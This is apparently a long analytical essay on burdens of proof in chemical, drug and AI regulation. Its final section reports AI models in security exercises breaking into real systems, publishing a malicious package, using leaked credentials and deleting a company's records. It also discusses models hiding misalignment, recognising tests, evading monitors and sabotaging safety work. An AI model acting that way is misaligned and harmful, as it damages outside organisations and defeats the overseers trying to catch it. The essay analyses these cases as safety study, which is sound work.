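These criticisms are fair, but the dialogue is still useful because designers can learn to look for assumptions they could remove, whether or not this takes a special talent. For example, the company should have searched for misuses of the print function, which would have blocked one attack. Making the safe version the default would also mean that security no longer depended on every engineer remembering which version to use.

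Coral's short arguments still depend on assumptions that only failed attacks can support, such as that nobody can reverse the hash function. When designers cannot remove an assumption, they can sometimes add a second so that an attacker must defeat both. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in combination with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so the 2022 attack on SIKE was not enough to expose what users had sent. If Valsorda is right about those curves, anyone who recorded that traffic may soon be able to read it.

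## Chemicals and medicines: laws that place the burden on opposite sides

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rarely been able to remove an industrial chemical from the market easily. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a chemical already in use stayed on sale unless the EPA proved that it posed an unreasonable risk. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when the agency began its work, and companies did not have to supply safety data on any of them. Medicines have the opposite default. Since 1962 an American company has had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it cannot sell a drug that nobody has studied.

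### Ten years of work on asbestos

The EPA had about as strong a case against asbestos, a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral, as it could have hoped for. Workers who breathe in asbestos dust can develop lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA opened proceedings in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public hearings. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Asbestos companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

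The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that TSCA required the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately, and a total ban was the most burdensome option the law listed. The ban could not stand if there was "any other regulation that would achieve an acceptable level of risk". In their view, the EPA should have started with the mildest option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only after showing that the milder one was inadequate. Instead, it had compared the effects of keeping the existing rules with the effects of allowing no new asbestos.

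This burden reversed the usual advantage of the critic over the designer, because the EPA had to prove the universal statement that no milder rule would be enough. The companies needed only one plausible alternative, such as the stricter workplace controls that they said could cut brake workers' exposure by as much as 90%.

The court also thought parts of the ban cost far too much:

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
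|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.3 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The whole ban cost an average of about $2 million to $5 million per life saved, because most of the lives saved came from banning the brakes. Some of the other bans cost far more per life. The judges remarked in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill about twice as many Americans over the same period as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

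Some of these figures looked bad because the EPA counted lives saved only until 2000, although a twenty-year-old starting work at the time of the ruling would still be at risk more than thirty years after 2000. The EPA asked the court to treat the lives saved later as an additional, unquantified benefit. The court replied that such benefits could tip a close case but could not justify a ban regardless of its cost. The criticism of the calculation is fair, but the companies gained from the gap in the evidence, since asbestos stayed on sale while those later deaths remained uncounted.

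The court's best argument was that the EPA had not assessed the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. The agency had declined to do so because it was more worried about asbestos. The court found the EPA's evidence on brakes impressive and might have upheld that part of the ban, but a study the EPA had commissioned found that the substitutes might not be safe, especially in older cars with brakes designed for asbestos. One of its authors testified that the extra deaths from skidding would probably outnumber any lives saved. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. The EPA estimated that PVC plants could be causing up to 20 cancer deaths a year.

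The court answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. A regulator that bans a product implicitly claims that people will be safer with whatever replaces it, and it should have some evidence for that. The court did not require the EPA to find and test every substitute, but the agency had to respond when someone produced credible evidence that one was dangerous.

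### Five chemicals in almost forty years

Within a week of the ruling, environmentalists were calling it proof that TSCA was inadequate, according to press coverage cited by Nakayama (1992). The agency did not use its main power under TSCA to restrict another existing chemical until after Congress amended the law in 2016.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, kept a tally. In GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, published in 2013, the total since 1976 was five chemicals or groups of chemicals, out of tens of thousands in commerce. One of the five was asbestos. (GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gave the number as nine, apparently because it did not count only existing chemicals.)

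The total could be low for reasons other than the burden of proof, since many chemicals are harmless in normal use and the EPA often preferred to act under other laws. But EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the standard for proving unreasonable risk was so high that it had generally discouraged them from trying. The EPA also had trouble getting evidence, because it had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could require a company to supply data on those risks. *Columbia*'s engineers faced the same problem when they needed photographs of the wing to justify requesting them.

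The number of deaths caused by the 1991 ruling is harder to estimate, because American asbestos use had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that. By the early 2020s it had fallen to a few hundred tonnes a year. Lawsuits by sick workers did much of what the EPA had tried to do by regulation. The lawsuits succeeded because asbestos causes a distinctive disease, which lawyers can trace to particular products. If a solvent slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, hardly anyone can prove in court that it caused their own cancer.

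### What the 2016 amendment changed

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, although it still considers cost when choosing how to address the risk. Congress also told the agency to review existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, and let it order companies to test chemicals without first having to prove a risk.

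The default changed more for new chemicals. Previously, a company could start production 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency objected. Now it must wait for the EPA's decision on the chemical's risk. For existing chemicals, the EPA still bears the burden of proof, and courts must still overturn restrictions that lack "substantial evidence".

The EPA has struggled to use its new powers. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning. The first court to rule on one of its test orders threw the order out. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024) reports that the judges held that the EPA could not defend the order with information that had not been public when the agency issued it.

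The EPA suffered a larger defeat on September 15, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, which had also overturned the asbestos ban, vacated its entire rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers. The solvent's vapour can kill within minutes in an enclosed space. Hoang and colleagues, in a 2021 medical study, counted 85 deaths from it in the United States between 1980 and 2018, most of them at work. The EPA's 2024 rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict limits on the other 13. It limited workers' exposure to an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with the existing workplace limit of 25.

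Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes two of the court's main reasons. The EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the agency must find an unreasonable risk in each use it restricts. The court also found no substantial evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. According to Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, the judges also stressed that TSCA's substantial evidence test is stricter than the test agencies face under ordinary administrative law.

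The objection about uses is reasonable in principle, since a solvent may be deadly in a bathroom and harmless in a sealed factory system, but it may make little practical difference here. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, notes that a 2020 evaluation, under the first Trump administration, found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses.

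The assumption about protective equipment is a clearer example of a burden of proof. If nobody has good data on how often workers wear respirators, a cautious regulator will assume that some do not. The court required evidence for that assumption, so the missing data counted against the restriction. In 1991 it had similarly told the EPA to assume that the government would make reasonable efforts to enforce its own workplace rules. The 2026 ruling removed the 2024 bans and limits while the EPA considers what to do next, but it did not declare methylene chloride safe.

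Two months later the same court left a ban in place, again without deciding whether the evidence justified it. In 2024 the EPA had banned several uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in commercial use in the country. Industry groups argued that the ban went too far, while health groups and unions argued that it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because the challengers had the burden of showing standing, the right to bring the case, and none had met it. The industry groups had devoted barely two sentences of their opening brief to standing.

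Other courts may weigh missing evidence differently. Borst (2026) reports in *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule* that in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the EPA either to tighten its limits on the flame retardant decaBDE or to give better reasons for leaving recycling and waste unregulated. An agency may therefore also need evidence to support a decision not to regulate. In a separate case over the solvent trichloroethylene, a group of states has filed a brief defending the practice of judging a chemical as a whole (California Attorney General, 2026).

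The EPA stopped defending that approach before the methylene chloride hearing in 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations. More than 30 scientists and health advocates protested that a proposed Senate overhaul of TSCA would weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees that fund the programme but was unlikely to change much else in the law.

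### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union reversed the default for existing chemicals in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required at higher volumes. A company that supplies no data cannot legally sell the substance. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, when the last deadline for existing chemicals passed. The agency publishes much of this information, so regulators elsewhere can use it too.

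For some of the most hazardous substances, companies must also apply for permission to continue each use. In 2016 the European Commission allowed a company to go on selling two lead-based pigments for uses such as road markings. Sweden objected that safer pigments were available. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission because nobody had ruled out every safer pigment. It held that the applicant has to show that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission must refuse permission if doubt remains. In the American asbestos case, by contrast, the burden was on the regulator, and the EPA lost because it had not ruled out every milder rule.

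REACH sometimes places the burden on authorities instead of industry. A substance that does not need this special permission stays on sale once a company has registered it, and authorities that want to restrict it have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

Poor data has been a serious problem. For years, a registration needed little more than an entry in every required field, so companies could often satisfy the "no data, no market" rule by submitting a complete form. They could also argue that a test was unnecessary because a similar chemical had already passed it. This saves money and spares animals, but it is reliable only if the chemicals are similar enough. When the agency examined selected registrations in 2018, about three-quarters lacked important safety information. It had chosen ones that looked weak, so the overall share was probably lower. The EU originally required checks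 on only 5% of registrations and later raised this to 20%.

A company that submitted a poor file could usually keep selling its chemical while the agency asked for more information. The Nimrod's safety case had the same weakness, because the aircraft kept flying while its hazards remained unresolved. Automatically withdrawing registration after a missed deadline would give companies a much stronger reason to supply good data. The Commission planned to propose a reform of REACH in late 2025, but its review board rejected the supporting analysis that September, and the Commission missed that date.

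### From automatic approval to proof of effectiveness

American drug law once had much the same default as TSCA's old rule for new chemicals. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze, and sold it without testing its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The government could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

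Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, approval was automatic, so a drug could be approved because its reviewer was slow or overworked.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data poor and asked for more, which restarted the review period. She did this repeatedly for more than a year, and became more suspicious after reading a British doctor's report of nerve damage in users. In November 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 babies were affected worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials.

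When Kelsey held thalidomide back, she had no evidence of birth defects and could not have proved that the drug was dangerous, so it would have stayed on sale under TSCA's standard for existing chemicals.

The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass a stalled reform bill in October 1962. The FDA now had to approve each drug before anyone could sell it, and the company had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. (TSCA also uses the phrase "substantial evidence", but there the EPA needs the evidence.) The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and thought patients were wasting money on medicines that did nothing.

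The FDA arranged a review of medicines approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective for their claimed uses.

### The drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market. It predicted that the number would have stayed at around 40, and he attributed the whole difference to the new law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing out on new drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all their spending on medicines.

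Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Peltzman's method also counted a minor variation on an old antihistamine as one new drug, the same as a breakthrough. He estimated the waste on useless drugs from how sales changed as doctors gained experience, so his estimate missed any drug whose uselessness doctors never noticed.

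In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

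William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied delay instead. He found that among drugs introduced from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap he called the "drug lag". He later estimated that one of the missing drugs, the beta-blocker practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But by 1975 British doctors had found that practolol could severely damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The FDA's caution had protected Americans from practolol. Still, Wardell was right about the value of beta-blockers. Trials later showed that other beta-blockers save many heart-attack patients, and American patients had to wait for these drugs.

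Some of the lag came from slow reviews, which Congress could speed up without lowering the standard of proof. Starting in 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and review times fell by about half. Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that nearly two-thirds of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe during the previous decade had reached Americans first.

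Demanding proof of effectiveness can save lives as well as money. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial of two such drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, since heart patients often die anyway.

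### A standard that depends on the disease

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article, argues that the FDA is bound to be too strict because of how people assign blame. Newspapers can name the victims when the agency approves a harmful drug, but nobody can identify the people who die because it delays a good one, so they are in an "invisible graveyard". The agency is in the same position as the official described earlier, who feels all of the loss and only a tenth of the benefit. But a bias towards caution does not show how strict the standard should be.

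Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate the answer to the question in their paper's title, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* A trial can make a useless drug look effective, or it can fail to detect an effective one. For a trial of a given size, reducing one risk increases the other. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose half the drugs that reach a final trial are effective. Put the trial's result on a scale where useless drugs average 0 and effective ones average *d*, with chance variation following a bell curve of standard deviation 1. The regulator approves any drug that scores above *c*. Let *A* be the harm from approving a useless drug and *R* the harm from rejecting an effective one. If *φ* is the height of the bell curve, raising *c* slightly prevents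 harm in proportion to *Aφ*(*c*) and causes harm in proportion to *Rφ*(*c* − *d*). At the best cut-off the two are equal:

*Aφ*(*c*) = *Rφ*(*c* − *d*)

Since *φ*(*z*) is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), taking logarithms gives

*c* = *d*/2 + ln(*A*/*R*)/*d*

Suppose the trial is large enough to detect an effective drug 90% of the time under the usual 2.5% standard, which makes *d* about 3.24. The best standard is then as follows:

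| Approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting an effective one | Useless drugs that pass | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 1% | 18% |
| Three times as bad | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equally bad | 5% | 5% |
| A tenth as bad | 18% | 1% |

The conventional standard therefore makes sense if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting an effective one. That is plausible for a mild illness that already has a good treatment, but very hard to believe for a disease that kills most patients within a year.

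Isakov and colleagues used American data on death and disability to estimate the harms for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, they calculated that the best standard would let through 27.9% of useless drugs, about eleven times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure was 1.2%, stricter than the usual standard. The reasoning is the same as for the B/(B + L) threshold, with benefits and losses that vary by disease.

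The result depends most on how many of the tested drugs work. If half do, and the trial is the same size as in the example, a 27.9% standard would mean that about 22% of approved drugs were useless. If only one in ten works, about 72% would be useless, compared with 20% under the conventional standard. A looser standard might itself lower the proportion of tested drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test weak candidates. Patients who take a useless drug may also miss a trial of something better. Deadlier diseases do justify weaker proof, but the FDA should not simply adopt the 27.9% standard.

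Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions on the basis of early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. But a drug can stay on sale for years after that trial fails. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, and in 2019 the confirming trial found no benefit. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but Makena stayed on sale until 2023 because its manufacturer contested its removal.

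### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle is the general idea behind rules that require evidence of safety first. Its versions vary greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists wrote in 1998, goes much further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

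The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. It forbids approving a new drug that might kill people, but it also forbids waiting, because patients might die without the drug. It likewise forbids both banning and permitting asbestos brakes, since a ban might cause crashes and continued use might cause cancer. Sunstein thought people miss the contradiction because they notice only some of the dangers. A new chemical is easy to picture and somebody is selling it, while the harm from not having it is spread among people who will never know they were harmed.

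This objection is decisive against any rule that forbids whatever might cause serious harm. It is much weaker against a burden of proof, which makes one option the default, rather than forbidding both, and specifies what evidence would justify the other. The FDA's rule does not paralyse anyone, since the drug stays off the market until the trials succeed. But Sunstein's argument still applies to the choice of default, which "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle. Somebody has to compare the harm from wrongly keeping a drug off the market with the harm from wrongly allowing it on, as Isakov and colleagues did.

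Several philosophers have tried to save the precautionary principle by narrowing it. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst case of the other options unacceptable. A cosmetic ingredient that might cause birth defects could meet these conditions, because people can easily do without it. A drug for pancreatic cancer would not, because patients die without it. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), added a test of consistency. If a suspicion of cancer is enough to ban asbestos pipe, it should also be enough to ban the PVC that would replace it, so anyone who wants to ban only asbestos needs a standard of evidence that asbestos meets and PVC does not.

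Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophic or irreversible harm, partly for an economic reason. If a mistake cannot be undone, it is worth giving something up to delay the decision until more is known. He also points out that this needs care, because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient waiting for a drug. Either choice can also risk a large-scale catastrophe, as when a regulator decides how quickly to release a vaccine in a pandemic. The narrower principle is most useful when only one of the options can be corrected later.

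Around 1930, companies introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants to replace gases that poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and would have passed any safety test a regulator could have devised at the time. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published evidence that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The EPA restricted their use in aerosols in 1978, one of its five actions under the old TSCA, and a worldwide phase-out began in 1989. Scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close only in the 2060s. A regulator in 1930 could not have known to test for ozone loss, but a chemist could have measured how slowly CFCs break down and seen that any problem discovered later would last for generations.

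## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its outside review

No American law requires an AI company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas a drug company must prove that a medicine works before selling it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its own burden of proof in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its most recent attempt to meet that burden, the 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend, as "low". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, thought the rating was probably right but the argument for it was inadequate.

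### "Cannot rule out" in May 2025

Anthropic's policy used to depend mainly on thresholds. Once a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

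Under this rule, uncertainty counted against the company, as it does when the FDA reviews a new drug. But the default was much milder, because customers still got the model and the main drawbacks were some extra computing and some refusals to answer honest biologists. A modest suspicion is enough to justify a precaution with such small drawbacks, just as it should have been enough to justify photographing *Columbia*'s wing.

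A precaution also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the classifiers' coverage from May 2025 until April 2026. Like the Nimrod's fire-suppression system, the classifiers provided no protection in the affected contractor chats.

Anthropic made a similar choice about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company was finding it increasingly hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so rather than argue about the threshold, it wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work.

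Under the third version of the policy, adopted that same month, Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months assessing how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. The policy still has thresholds, and the August report revised the ones for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still has a duty to supply evidence, but it dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, which weakened the default that gave this duty force.

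### Eight claims and a rating

The misalignment section of the August report assesses the situation on July 15, 2026. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, or actively undermine it. It might plant flaws in code or training data that would help a later misaligned model. It might copy itself to outside computers, run unnoticed inside Anthropic, or interfere with another AI developer or a government.

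The argument that these are unlikely to happen has eight main claims:

| | What Anthropic claims | Problems it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to evade oversight. | Hidden ones |
| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment already observed is low. | Known ones |
| 3 | Severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. | Unknown ones |
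| 4 | The expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular situations is low. | Unknown ones |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from observed misalignment, or from misalignment confined to particular situations. | Known and unknown ones |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from widespread hidden misalignment. | Unknown ones |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover enough of the danger. | Ones missing from the list |
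| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low. | Deliberate ones |

To combine the claims, Anthropic divides naturally arising misalignment into the observed kind, the hidden widespread kind and the hidden kind that appears only in particular situations. For each it estimates, roughly,

expected harm = (chance that it exists) × (harm if nothing stops it) × (chance that safeguards fail)

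and then adds the results. Observed misalignment certainly exists, so its contribution is small only if the harm is small and the safeguards work. Widespread hidden misalignment could be disastrous, and Anthropic is not very confident that its safeguards would contain it. Its contribution is small only if Claim 3 is right and it almost certainly does not exist.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "very low". Anthropic kept that rating in an update on a model called Mythos Preview, but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

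### What a clean search is worth here

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. It had seen no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. It would be surprising for misalignment to appear after training with no sign of it beforehand. The company's tests of the models' behaviour had also found no such misalignment. Anthropic says that two of these lines make hidden misalignment "unlikely", the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

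Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they could not all be wrong for the same reason, but these four could. They all assume that a badly misaligned model would show detectable signs of it, so they depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to be able to act covertly. If Claim 1 is false, Anthropic should expect to find no such signs whether or not its models are misaligned.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a separate 10% chance that it can hide. Tests before release catch a misaligned model 95% of the time if it cannot hide and never if it can. The monitors used after release have the same catch rates. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned falls from 10% to 1.6%, and the chance that it is misaligned and will also get past the monitors is 1.1%.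 Multiplying 1.6% by 14.5%, the share of misaligned models that the monitors miss on average, gives only 0.2%, about a fifth of the correct figure. The average is too low here because a misaligned model that has passed the tests can probably hide, so the monitors will probably miss it too.

Anthropic seems aware of this, since it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to work against widespread hidden misalignment. It also admits four limitations, all of which concern how well its search can detect misalignment. Models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. They may also recognise tests more often than it believes, and behave differently in them. Misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Finally, capabilities or behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with older models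 a poor guide.

Other parts of the report give more reason for doubt. It discloses that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, and that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had once run unmonitored. Mowshowitz discusses both disclosures in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model that is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to leave things out, which makes reading the reasoning a weaker test.

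Claim 5 is easier to defend because Anthropic breaks part of it into steps that somebody can check. Anthropic argues that a model set on causing harm would usually have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors are running, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that Anthropic would then act. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being caught, thirty attempts have a 96% chance of exposing the model. The argument fails where one successful attempt is enough to cause the harm, since a single attempt would probably go uncaught, so Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately.

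### Four incidents and two scans

Anthropic's ability to find misbehaviour in its own records was soon tested. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

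In each case the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target as an exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests.

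Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it thought might have had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

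Reading the 141,000 transcripts could not reveal incidents in any others, so Anthropic then searched about 481 million. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The second scan found all four incidents again, which is moderately good evidence that it can detect such incidents. If it had a 50% chance of catching each one independently, it would have caught all four only one time in sixteen. But all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they were probably similar enough to be caught or missed together. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the scan.

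The scan is much weaker evidence about the dangers described in the August report. A search for signs of internet access could plausibly find a model copying itself to outside computers, but it would almost certainly miss one that quietly does poor work on safety research, however many transcripts it covers.

The incidents also took a worryingly long time to come to light. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the earliest of the first three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. So both had happened by July 15, the date the risk report describes, and Anthropic knew about neither. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it was doing in any of the four incidents. If a developer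 takes months to notice actions its models don't hide, it should take little reassurance from having seen no sign of hidden ones.

### The test nobody had run

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It later built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs of this simulation before release would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. But Anthropic had never given a model a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. More runs of its existing tests would not have helped, just as repeated tests with slow typing did not reveal the Therac-25's fault to AECL's engineers.

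Newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but it is hard to say how large. They did so only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) meanwhile had its own incident when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its standard practice at the time, and with the cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The four incidents in Anthropic's own records involved seven runs out of the 481 million transcripts it scanned, or about one in 69 million. Both rates can be accurate, because hardly any of those transcripts put a model in circumstances like AISI's. A low average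 rate is weak evidence of what a model will do in an unusual situation, just as the low average error rate of Intel's flawed chip didn't protect customers whose calculations used the affected numbers.

### Which safety claims failed

The incidents disprove the claim that Claude models will not attack real outsiders when running without cyber safeguards. They also show that Anthropic's pre-release tests could not be relied on to reveal misalignment this severe, which Anthropic accepts.

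Anthropic also revised its first explanation. On July 30 it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. Researchers then edited the evidence the model saw and re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, stronger signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

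Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that the exercise did not permit it. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually kept going when the researchers re-ran the incident.

Released products have safeguards that the tests lacked, so the claim that they are safe from this particular behaviour still holds. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate set for autonomous coding would have blocked two of them. But one new set of monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident, which involved Mythos 5.

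Claim 1 also still holds, because a model that makes no attempt to hide is not evidence that models can hide well. Claim 3 holds too. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task, so this looks like a known fault with worse consequences than expected. Those consequences are a greater challenge to Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm. When Anthropic published the risk report, it had not yet read the transcripts of the AISI incident, which were among the evidence most relevant to that claim.

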